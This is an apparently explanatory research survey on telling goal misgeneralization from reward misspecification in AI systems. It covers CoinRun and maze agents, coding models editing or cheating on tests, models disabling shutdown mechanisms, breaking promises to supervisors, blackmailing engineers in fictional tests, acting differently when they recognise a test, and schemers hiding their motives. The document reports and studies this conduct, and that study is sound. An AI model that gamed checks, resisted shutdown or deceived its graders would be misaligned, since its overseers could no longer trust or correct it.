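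To distinguish generalization from copying, developers can record which model wrote each example, what prompt it was given, and which reward helped select the example. They can also measure the habit immediately before and after each training stage. If the habit becomes more common in ordinary answers during reinforcement learning, while the Nerdy reward is applied only in the Nerdy condition, that suggests generalization, whereas a jump during fine-tuning suggests copying. Neither result is conclusive, because earlier fine-tuning on goblin-filled answers may have made the habit easier for later rewards to amplify.

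Finding goblins in the fine-tuning data also does not show how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from them. Some methods are designed to trace a behaviour to the training examples that caused it, but their accuracy is hard to check on an ordinary training set because nobody knows which examples those are. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) therefore tests such methods by planting bad examples in the training data.

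Filtering out a word may also leave some traces of the habit. Kim and Choi cite earlier experiments in which models trained on another model's number sequences or code acquired that model's traits, even though researchers had filtered the data.

### When the reward and the cause come apart

A reward can favour a behaviour without being the reason it became common. Models change during reinforcement learning for many reasons, such as learning the required format or settling on their most typical answers. Kim and Choi measured these changes in an experiment where one language model, the judge, scored the outputs of another. They trained models in pairs that differed only in which animal the judge had been made to prefer. The changes that both models in a pair shared varied by 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the effect of the judge's preference. Someone who watched a single run could easily have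 attributed a change to the judge's preference when it would have happened anyway.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* controls for this problem with a training run that uses the same data and number of steps but random rewards. If a habit grows just as much under random rewards, the real reward is probably not responsible.

The same experiment by Kim and Choi shows that audits that search for particular words can miss a judge's preference. The models wrote only invented syllables or numbers, and the rules blocked the animals' names, so an auditor who searched these rollouts for the word "elephant" would have found nothing and might have concluded that the judge didn't favour elephants. But the judge's preference had affected which meaningless strings scored well. In 17 of the 48 versions of the experiment, the model's own preference moved detectably towards the judge's animal, including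 in some versions where it wrote only numbers. The models were small and so were the effects. A shift within the observed range changed the odds between two animals' names by about 7 percent, and the models' sampled choices hardly changed.

Rewarding one behaviour can also produce a related behaviour that was never rewarded. Anthropic found that training its model Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research. An audit that looked only for rewarded sabotage could miss that the reward for cheating was the source. The auditor therefore also has to check whether milder or more general versions of the behaviour were rewarded, which requires guessing which behaviours the model might generalize from.

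A falling rate is also hard to interpret. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models had blackmailed engineers in fictional tests. They considered three explanations: that safety training had accidentally encouraged blackmail, that other training had generalized badly, or that safety training had left a gap. They concluded that the gap was mainly responsible, because nearly all the safety training was ordinary chat without tools, whereas the models used tools in the tests.

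Their evidence included experiments in which alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning. This counts against the idea that the rewards as a whole encouraged blackmail, but average alignment can improve even if a few tasks rewarded bad behaviour. Anthropic's investigation of the 2026 cyber-test incidents used similar evidence and found no single root cause.

### What outsiders can check

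People outside a company usually cannot run a reward audit, because they don't have the rollouts or the scores. They can still estimate how often a model misbehaves. Williams and colleagues had new models write the final reply in 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates differed from the real rates in ChatGPT by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. But even an accurate estimate of how often a model mentions goblins would not show how those mentions were scored in training.

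Outsiders can partly audit the training signal of open models. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compares OLMo-3 and Tülu-3 models before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning, and after training on preferences between answers. This comparison can show when a habit appeared, and outsiders can then examine the data from that stage if the developer has published it.

Outsiders can also recreate part of a case. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) instructed a small open model to act as a nerdy mentor and always include a goblin, collected its answers to 10,000 ordinary prompts, and kept only those that mentioned a goblin. Fine-tuning on this dataset isolates the effect of imitation, since it involves no reward. It can show how far the copied habit spreads in a small model, but not how many of GPT-5.5's goblin mentions came from imitation.

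## Testing the model where the candidate goals disagree

A reward audit shows which behaviour training rewarded, but not what the model learned to pursue. An investigator can learn more by testing the finished model on a distinguishing input, which is a situation where the goals it might have learned would lead to different behaviour. One example is a CoinRun level with the coin moved away from the end. This test requires no training records, so outsiders can run it too.

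The investigator first lists candidate goals, which should include the intended goal, the training reward if it differs, and anything that always accompanied reward in training, such as a place or a colour. The investigator then finds inputs on which the goals would lead to different behaviour and writes down how often each goal would produce each outcome, including by luck. These predictions have to come before the test, because someone who has already seen the result can usually think of a goal that fits it.

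### When two goals disagree

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives a formal definition. Let R be the true goal, P a proxy, and V_R(π, θ) the average discounted reward that policy π earns under R in level θ. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal:

argmax_π V_P(π, θ) ⊆ argmax_π V_R(π, θ)

A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy scores more than C below the best possible score under the true goal.

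The paper's example is a mouse in a maze. The true goal gives 1 point for reaching a piece of cheese, and the proxy gives 1 point for first reaching the top left corner. Suppose the corner is four steps away, each step after the first reduces a reward by 10 percent, and the episode continues after the mouse finds the cheese. The table compares the best score for the true goal with the worst score of a mouse that takes a shortest route to the corner and stays there.

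| Position of the cheese | Best score | Worst score of a corner-seeking mouse | Type of level |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the corner | 0.73 | 0.73 | Non-distinguishing |
| Two steps along the only route to the corner | 0.90 | 0.90 | Non-distinguishing |
| Two steps along one of two equally short routes | 0.90 | 0 | Distinguishing |
| Three steps away, down a side passage | 0.81 | 0 | Distinguishing |

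Moving the cheese therefore does not always show which goal the mouse is pursuing. If the cheese lies on the only route to the corner, a corner-seeking mouse collects it as quickly as a cheese-seeking one. If there are two equally short routes, a corner-seeking mouse may still find the cheese by luck, so one successful run is weak evidence that the mouse seeks cheese. One of the paper's tests addresses this by keeping the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed and placing the cheese in 122 different positions. Some trained agents found it in only part of the maze, which a test with one or two positions could have missed.

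### The coin, the wall and the keys

Langosco and colleagues ran the original experiments in arcade-style games. They usually trained each agent on 100,000 levels with varied layouts, so it had to learn general skills instead of memorizing a sequence of moves.

The CoinRun agent generally ran past a coin that had moved, but an agent that ignores the coin will still touch it sometimes. The researchers therefore measured how often an agent touched an invisible coin. Even agents that had only seen the coin at the end of the level touched the visible coin more often than that, so they may not have ignored it completely.

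Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels made such misses much rarer, and larger shares reduced them further. The researchers separately counted runs in which the agent died or got stuck as capability failures. The drop in misses suggests that the bias towards running right was weak enough for a few counterexamples to overcome, but 2 percent is not a general threshold. In the maze with the cheese usually in the corner, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* found that standard training needed about 10 percent.

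The CoinRun agent might have learned to run right, or to go to the wall at the end of the level, where the coin always sat. Either proxy fits its behaviour. Moving the coin can't separate these two goals, because an agent that is running right also stops at the wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. If the runs were independent, we can be 95 percent confident that the agent stops at the wall no more than about 2.6 percent of the times it reaches it.

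In the same experiment, the trained system's two linked networks implied different goals. The actor chooses moves, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. With the permeable wall, its estimate was highest just before the agent reached the wall and fell once the agent had passed through. An investigator who inferred the goal from the critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was to be at the wall, and would have predicted its behaviour incorrectly.

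Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to reach cheese in mazes. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agents went to that corner even after the cheese had been moved. When the cheese's position varied within a region around the corner during training, the agents still relied on location until that region was quite large.

In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places. The test replaced it with a red line and a yellow gem, so the agent could match either the shape or the colour. Excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem, the agent went to the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102).

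In the last game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. In this game the proxy, collecting keys, had never matched the reward exactly. It was a good guide to reward only while keys were scarce, and it offered more frequent signs of progress than opening chests did.

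### A goal that was not on the list

This kind of test can only distinguish among goals that someone thought to list. The test with the yellow gem seemed to show that the agent preferred colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and found a different explanation for this apparent preference.

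The agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered agents a green line and a yellow gem, many chose the line, which an agent that simply sought yellow things would not do. Others chose the gem. The researchers propose that the agents choosing the line had learned to look mainly at the green grid, and the others at the red one. In a version with black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green and a red line explained 56 percent of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the colour grid accounts for a good part of the behaviour, but not all of it.

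In a batch of 512 agents trained to find a white line, the agents differed only in the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. Exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A test result therefore applies to the particular model tested, and retraining by the same procedure may produce a model with a different goal.

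### Ruling out incompetence

An agent that misses the coin may be pursuing something else or may simply be lost. Langosco and colleagues separate these cases by comparing two explanations of the path τ that the system took. An "agent" is a policy that heads for some goal. A "device" is a policy that follows a fixed table from what it senses to what it does. Each explanation covers many possible goals R or devices d, so the method averages over them, with prior weights η:

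p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

To count as goal misgeneralization, a path must score low under the training reward and be more probable, on average, for an agent than for a device. The researchers calculated these quantities on a 20-by-20 grid. The possible goals were all the accessible squares and the current location of the true goal. The devices chose each move according to the type of square in front of them. Both the agent and device explanations allowed for random mistakes.

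| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability that it came from an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Smaller logarithms mean more probable paths. The path of the system that went to the goal's old location is about 8 million times as probable for an agent as for a device, because the logarithms differ by 15.9. The random walk was more probable for a device, so the method correctly screened it out as a capability failure. The method doesn't separate a system with the wrong goal from one with the right goal, since both are agents, so the investigator needs the score to tell them apart.

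The researchers checked the definition on paths they had constructed to imitate each kind of behaviour, not on trained networks. They concede that sensible prior weights for goals are hard to choose and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

Shah and colleagues also require the system to be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little tuning would be enough to make it do the task well. Suppose the CoinRun agent can't recognise a coin in the middle of a level. It will still run right with great skill, and the comparison with devices will classify it as an agent, but Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure.

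### Weighing the result

Most investigators will count successes instead of calculating the probability of whole paths. Suppose they run a CoinRun agent on 20 levels with the coin moved, and it gets the coin in 5. An agent whose goal is the coin should get it in 95 percent of such levels, allowing for the occasional fall. An agent that just heads right should touch it by accident in 20 percent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a similar accident rate in their maze, where an agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object in roughly 20 percent of runs.

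If the runs are independent, the probability of exactly 5 successes is 15,504 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 0.17 for the agent that runs right, and 15,504 × 0.95⁵ × 0.05¹⁵ ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ for the agent that wants the coin. The likelihood ratio is

(0.20 / 0.95)⁵ × (0.80 / 0.05)¹⁵ ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁴.

Even someone who initially thought the goal was a million times as likely to be the coin as "run right" should now favour "run right" by about 480 million to one.

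This large number compares only two explanations. A confused agent that reached the coin by accident in 25 percent of levels would make the same result 1.16 times as probable as the agent that runs right would. Telling 20 percent from 25 percent would take many more runs of the same kind. The agent's final position in the 15 failed runs is more informative. Suppose that an agent that runs right ends 95 percent of its misses at the far end of the level, and a confused agent only 30 percent. If all 15 misses ended there, the evidence would favour "run right" over confusion by (0.95 / 0.30)¹⁵, or about 32 million to one.

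A ratio can also favour an explanation that fits badly. If the agent had got the coin in 12 of the 20 levels, the ratio would still favour "run right" by about 33 to one. But a right-running agent would get exactly 12 less than once in 10,000 tests, so the investigator should look for another explanation. One possibility is a goal between the two candidates. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while avoiding monsters, with shields for protection. Its training episodes were so short that monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, after the monsters had gone, it still collected more shields than it should have, but fewer than an agent that always preferred shields to apples would have.

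### Tests on language models

Shah and colleagues found an early example in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten worked examples in which it asked for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when asked for 6 + 2, it first asked what 6 was. Only an expression with no unknowns could distinguish the intended goal of asking for missing values from the proxy of asking at least one question before answering.

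Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a closer counterpart to CoinRun in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained small models on 1,266 of them, with the correct answer always at option A. The reward was correct on every example, but "solve the problem" and "choose A" earned the same reward. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the answers shuffled.

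| Model | Training | Accuracy | Chose option A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Answers shuffled | 67% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Answer always A | 26% | 99% |

Low accuracy alone could mean that training had damaged the model's mathematical ability. Mishra and colleagues therefore checked whether the written reasoning reached the right number before the model chose a wrong option. This happened in 29 percent of the smaller model's answers and 19 percent of those from a model with 3 billion parameters. When another language model judged the reasoning instead, the figures were 43 percent for the smaller model and 66 percent for the larger. The two measures differ, so the exact rate is uncertain, but both show that much of the ability survived. Larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy after the same training, so the training did not make every model favour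 the proxy over the correct answer.

The researchers also had the smaller model choose between a harmful option and honest work. It chose the harmful option in 84 percent of samples when that option was A, and in none when it was B. Swapping the positions showed that the model was choosing by letter and had not learned to prefer harm. Without the swap, the result would have looked alarming. They used only one such question, so this is a case study.

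Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Specifications Conflict*, apply this kind of swapping systematically. They give a model two conflicting rules and a question that the rules answer differently, then record whether the reply matches one rule, the other or neither. They test each conflict in four versions, swapping the order of the rules and the formats they are written in. Order usually mattered little, but when the model had no strong preference between two formats, it followed the rule presented last in 68 percent of the replies that matched either rule. These experiments measure which instruction a model follows, not a goal it learned in training, but a test of learned goals needs the same precaution.

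Researchers often want to separate two candidate goals in coding models, "do what the user specified" and "pass the tests". In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification, so a model could pass only by violating the specification. GPT-5 passed in 76 percent of tasks from real software projects where one expected value was wrong, and in 54 percent of those where the tests contradicted each other.

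These rates depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. On a set of shorter programming problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92 percent of tasks under a loose prompt and 1 percent under a strict one, which included an instruction to stop and explain any faulty test. For o3, an earlier OpenAI model, the rate fell from above 85 percent to 33 percent. The loosest prompt included an instruction to pass all the tests, so cheating there could have been an attempt to obey. But both models still cheated in more than 85 percent of tasks without that instruction. When told clearly what to do instead, GPT-5 would usually give up passing the tests, whereas o3 often would not.

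*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes a cleaner version of this comparison. It adds a passage saying that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test, but still says that the task is accepted when all the tests pass, so the instructions become clearer while the incentive stays the same. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) adds a check for ability. Besides showing a model tests that fit one of two rules, the researchers describe each rule explicitly and see whether the model can program it.

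Clarifying an instruction can also help distinguish between more alarming goals. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, several of which sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. These models might have been trying to survive or just to complete the task. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro that complying with shutdown took priority over the task, and the model stopped resisting. This counts against a strong drive to survive, but a weak one that gives way to clear instructions would produce the same result.

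Some candidate goals predict that behaviour will change gradually as the situation changes, so an investigator can check more than a single choice. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* describes a coding task in which a check blocked Kimi K2 Thinking from saving its work because a library had existing errors. The model bypassed the check in 13 percent of runs instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding effort. It never advised someone else to leave the errors, which it would sometimes have done if it had mistakenly thought they should stay.

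Changing one factor at a time can miss causes that overlap. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson studied why Kimi K2.5 warned investors about a company that sold surveillance technology to Myanmar's government. Removing the ethical concerns from the documents cut the rate of warnings from 65 to 35 percent, and removing several concerns together cut it to about 3 percent. Changing the country to Sweden had no effect by itself, but it reduced the rate once the researchers removed other reasons to object.

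Even a harmless detour can reveal a model's preference. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, navigate grids containing a key but no door. The model picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs. When the key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model picked it up in 67 percent of runs. The result resembles that of the keys-and-chests experiment, but nobody had trained this model on the grids, so it can't show whether a reward for collecting keys was at fault.

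### From the test result to the training reward

Under the score definition, a distinguishing input can show which failure occurred only if the training reward also applies to it. Mishra and colleagues rewarded the correct option, and that rule still applies when the answers are shuffled. Choosing A then scores badly whenever A is wrong, so the failure is goal misgeneralization.

The agent's choice of the yellow gem is harder to classify. It was trained with a reward for reaching a yellow line, and the test maze contained none. If the designers wanted it to seek lines, going to the gem was goal misgeneralization, but if they wanted it to seek yellow things, it was correct. The original reward is consistent with both aims, so the experiment shows what the agent preferred but not that anything went wrong.

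Outsiders face the same limit with ImpossibleBench because they see only the cheating rate. The cheating is objective misspecification if the developer rewarded passing whatever tests were supplied, and goal misgeneralization if the developer rewarded code that met the specification.

### Models that recognise a test

Inputs that distinguish the candidate goals are often strange, so a language model may notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Models that notice a test can also behave worse. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* cites work by Lindner and colleagues in which Gemini models recognised that they were being tested for a particular bad action and deliberately took that action.

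If a model recognises some of the tests, its clear preference can also look like a mixed one. Suppose a model pursues the proxy in ordinary use but recognises half of the tests and acts on the intended goal in those. With the success rates from the coin example, it would succeed in 57.5 percent of test runs, close to the result of 12 in 20 that fitted neither goal.

Aditya and Gerson distinguish a model that works out what a test is measuring from one that notices only that the setting is artificial. Only the first can adjust its answers to the test. Kimi K2.5 sometimes wrote that it might be in a simulation, but it warned investors about equally often whether or not it did so. This is some reassurance, though it covers only suspicions that the model wrote down.

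*Model Incrimination* reports a test of whether Kimi K2 Thinking understood that the user would object to its shortcut. The investigators let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting it to hide the evidence if it understood. It never hid the evidence, but this does not show that it failed to understand, because it might have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to cut corners but unwilling to hide it. The paper concludes that the shortcuts reflect a real preference for less effort, but is much less confident that the model did not know it was going against the user's wishes.

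## Changing what the model believes is rewarded

A model may learn to pursue the approval of its grader, the process that scores its work. This goal is unusually hard to test with distinguishing inputs, because the model acts exactly like one that pursues the intended objective whenever the grader rewards what the designers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for it by keeping the situation fixed and changing what the model believes its grader rewards. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

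### When approval and the intended goal coincide

Moving the coin exposed the CoinRun agent's goal because "run right" means the same thing in every level. A capable model whose goal is "do what the grader rewards" can work out what each test's grader rewards, which is usually the good behaviour, and do that, so the test may not expose its goal. Adding the test to the training data does not help either, because the model already earns full reward on it.

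Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor in deployment. The boat that circled the lagoon earned a high score but was not reward-seeking in this sense, because it had no notion of a grader. A training version of OpenAI's o3 showed reward-seeking when a user asked it for an odd number. A stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model disregarded the request.

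Training may have no way to choose between approval and the intended goal. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, imagine a coding agent that earns reward for passing test cases and for pleasing a reward model. They ask which motivations would earn the most reward, and find three very different kinds that do equally well:

- A reward-seeker wants the reward itself.
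- A schemer has some long-term aim, such as power, and earns reward so that it will still have influence after deployment.
- A patchwork of narrower motives, such as passing tests and flattering the reward model, can add up to the same behaviour.

The intended motivation matches the other three only if the reward has no flaws. If some test cases are wrong, an agent that wants to write correct code will fail them, while agents with the other three motivations will pass.

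When several motivations fit equally well, inductive bias determines which one the model learns, but arguments about which it favours conflict. A single goal that applies everywhere may be simpler than a collection of narrower ones. Far more long-term goals lead to scheming than to reward-seeking, but a schemer has to keep working out why reward is useful, and training may favour models that skip this step. A follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, warns against inferring a model's motive from its cheating, since a model that cheats on tests may want reward or may have picked up a narrow habit of cheating.

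### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues call their method contrastive synthetic document fine-tuning. They pick a choice that doesn't affect whether code works, such as building a list with a comprehension (a compact one-line form) or with a for-loop. They describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions while another party, such as the users, prefers loops. They use a language model to expand the description into about 9,200 news articles, memos, academic papers and other documents, then fine-tune a copy of the model being studied on them. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.

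Both copies then do the same coding tasks. If R is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the measure of reward-seeking is

gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions).

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. The researchers usually convert the rates to log-odds before computing the gap, because a rate near 0 or 100 percent can't move much further toward that limit.

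The documents describe only what each party prefers. If they also described AI models adopting a style, the copies might simply imitate those models.

Early trials gave the model a belief about only one party. A model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions. Its behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the shift couldn't show whom the model was trying to please. Adding an opposing party and stating that the two disagree is meant to stop the model from inferring one party's view from the other's.

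### Why a prompt is not enough

It would be much easier to state the grader's preference in the prompt, as investigators do when they replay an incident with edited text. But a model might not believe what it reads there, because the beliefs are false and often absurd. A capable model may also recognise the conflict as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. In one run, GPT-5.5 wrote that it might be facing a "trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI".

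Højmark and colleagues also tried the prompt version, with the conflict in the user's message. GPT-5.5 sided with the grader over the two other parties by 19 and 40 percentage points. When they added a one-line label containing the words "subtle bug", it sided against the grader by 9 and 5 points. In the prompt version, o3 followed the grader both early and late in training, but this tendency did not consistently increase.

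The researchers think the prompt version missed a real increase in reward-seeking, partly because they expected reinforcement learning to cause one and the fine-tuning version found one. Without that expectation, the results show only that the two versions disagree. Both versions had correctly identified preferences that the researchers planted in models, so those checks don't show which version to trust. GPT-5.5's reversal is stronger evidence against the prompt version, because an irrelevant label should not change whom a model serves.

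Fine-tuning has the advantage only while models believe the documents. The researchers scanned about 80,000 runs and found one in which a model wondered whether the planted information was a red herring, though they could not detect doubts that a model didn't write down. In the discussion under their forum post about the study, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one of the researchers expects that fake documents may stop working on more capable models.

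### Models with known goals

Højmark and colleagues tested whether the method could recover a known answer by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the party it was trained to please. The grader-pleasing version, for example, favoured the grader over users by 81 points.

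The results for the user-pleasing version were less clear, as it sided slightly with the grader on three other kinds of coding task. The researchers attribute this to weak training, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and the extra training moved it towards users on every kind of task. That is plausible, but it means the sign of a single gap does not reliably identify a model's goal. A change in the gap after training is better evidence.

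The next check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained independently. Redwood rewarded them for code that passed unit tests, and both learned to edit the tests. The table shows the gap for comprehensions on short Python tasks, averaged over the grader's three opponents.

| Model | Gap before this training | Gap after it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
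| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood's impression had also been that the training affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly. Neither the documents nor the Python tasks involved editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that the models learned something broader than one trick.

### Results across o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints, or copies of the model saved at successive stages of a training run for o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't directly apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

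Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's average advantage over users, leadership and a fictional European law grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on some others. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the estimated probability that the grader's advantage over users had grown was 17 percent.

The researchers also tested every pair of parties that did not include the grader, such as users against leadership. Those gaps changed comparatively little, and they take this as evidence that training had not made the model more responsive to authorities in general. The comparison is weaker than it looks because these gaps were close to zero. Suppose later checkpoints absorbed documents three times as well. A small preference for the grader would then produce a gap three times as large, but indifference between users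 and leadership would still produce no gap.

Other checks address this alternative more directly. Every checkpoint recalled the grader's preferences almost perfectly when asked, but later checkpoints mentioned the documents more often while coding. On ten of the evaluations, among the runs with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned the documents rose from about 1 to 11 percent. The grader's advantage still grew when the researchers kept only runs that recalled the documents correctly, but on those ten evaluations this filter left at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's runs.

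In a test of honesty, a supervisor gives the model the access it needs for a coding task only if it promises never to use a certain tool, but the model cannot finish the task without that tool. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
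|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Swapping the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The honesty experiments only set the grader against the leadership, so they have no comparison pair without a grader.

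### What the two copies must share

The gap measures the effect of a belief only if the copies differ only in what they believe about who prefers what. They must start from the same checkpoint, train in the same way and face the same tasks. The documents about each party should also be equally long, varied and believable. Højmark and colleagues matched the documents' length to within about 500 tokens (word fragments) out of 10.2 million.

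Some side effects of the documents cancel out. Each copy reads as much about comprehensions as about loops, so a tendency to use whatever style the documents mention should affect both copies equally. But if the grader's documents have an advantage over the users' documents, such as being more believable, they push each copy towards whatever its own grader rewards and inflate the gap.

The researchers argue that such an advantage cannot explain a change between checkpoints, but this holds only if the advantage stays constant. They asked the early and late checkpoints to rate the realism of 300 documents about each party. The late checkpoint rated them all slightly lower, with no sign that the documents about the grader had gained an advantage. The researchers call this weak evidence, since a model's stated rating may not reflect what it absorbs in training.

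Random variation between runs is a smaller concern. Most results come from one fine-tuning run per condition, but when the researchers repeated one condition five times on a smaller model, the rates varied by at most four to six points. The five runs shared most of their documents, so fully independent runs would probably vary more.

Both halves of the belief also have to influence the model. In their written reasoning on four of the coding evaluations, the o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader's preferences far more than anyone else's. A copy that thinks only of the grader's preference might assume that users share it, as in the one-sided experiment. This selective recall could itself be a sign of reward-seeking, because the three versions of gpt-oss-120b also best recalled the preferences of the party they had learned to please.

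Mallen and Shlegeris raise a related possibility. An AI that wants to serve its developers might lose reward for refusing to cheat on a faulty test, and learn from this that the developers want cheating. It would then cheat because of a false belief rather than a wrong goal, and correcting the belief would stop the cheating. The honesty experiment provides some evidence against this explanation for o3. In one transcript, which the researchers selected as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that graders usually check whether the tests pass, and broke its promise.

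Finally, the fine-tuning must leave the model's goal intact, because the conclusion is about the model before fine-tuning. The three versions of gpt-oss-120b chose their own party's option in 67 to 72 percent of test scenarios before fine-tuning and in 37 to 46 percent afterwards. The method therefore partly weakens the goal it is meant to measure, though the models still favoured their own party over each of the others by about three to one.

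### Why both beliefs made the early checkpoint more honest

After fine-tuning, the early checkpoint broke its promise much less often, whichever belief it had learned. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more salient to both copies. Another possible explanation is that the early checkpoint was influenced by the preferences of both the leadership and the grader, and each copy had learned that one of them demands honesty. Training a third copy on documents that discuss honesty at length without saying what anyone prefers could distinguish the two explanations. If the topic alone is enough, that copy would also keep more of its promises.

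The late checkpoint, by contrast, broke its promise about as often as before fine-tuning when the leadership demanded honesty, but its rate fell to 9 percent when the grader did. Reminding it of honesty therefore had little effect unless the grader rewarded honesty. The comparison with the original rate supports the reward-seeking explanation for the late checkpoint. It also shows that neither fine-tuned copy's rate is a good estimate of how the early checkpoint originally behaved.

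### Approval as an end or as a means

A model may value approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid retraining and gain influence later. The contrastive gap does not distinguish these motives, because both lead the model to follow the grader during grading. If the grader can no longer affect the model's future, a model that values approval for its own sake still has a reason to please it, but a model that seeks approval as a means does not.

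Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses an experiment, called an honest test, that might separate them. Developers truthfully offer a model full control over its own training in an isolated environment. A model that cares only about its current reward should set the reward to its maximum, even though this reveals its motive, while a model that wants lasting influence should decline the offer to keep its motive hidden.

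The test works only if the model believes the offer. It may suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train the behaviour away. If they do, the model may learn to distrust later offers, or training may favour models that hide their motives better. Redwood Research suggests that developers could build a reputation for honesty or train the model to trust them, but concedes that both may fail.

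### Misspecification, misgeneralization or both

A reward-seeking model has learned the wrong goal, but that goal is so close to the training reward that its failures are hard to classify as objective misspecification or goal misgeneralization. The classification depends on the definition used and on whether the training rewards were correct.

| Definition | All training rewards were correct | Training rewarded some cheating |
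|---|---|---|
| Score in the new situation | Misspecification if the training reward would score the misbehaviour highly, otherwise misgeneralization | The same |
| Feedback in training | Misgeneralization | Misspecification, plus misgeneralization if the behaviour spreads |
| Cause | Probably misgeneralization | Open until someone retrains with a corrected reward |

Classified by score, the broken promise counts as misspecification if the training reward depended only on whether the code passed its tests, but as misgeneralization if the reward also penalised broken promises and the model misjudged this.

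Redwood's test-editing models show both objective misspecification and goal misgeneralization if we classify failures by whether the feedback was wrong. The feedback wrongly rewarded code that passed edited tests. Nobody had rewarded the models for following a grader's preferences about comprehensions, so that behaviour came from generalization.

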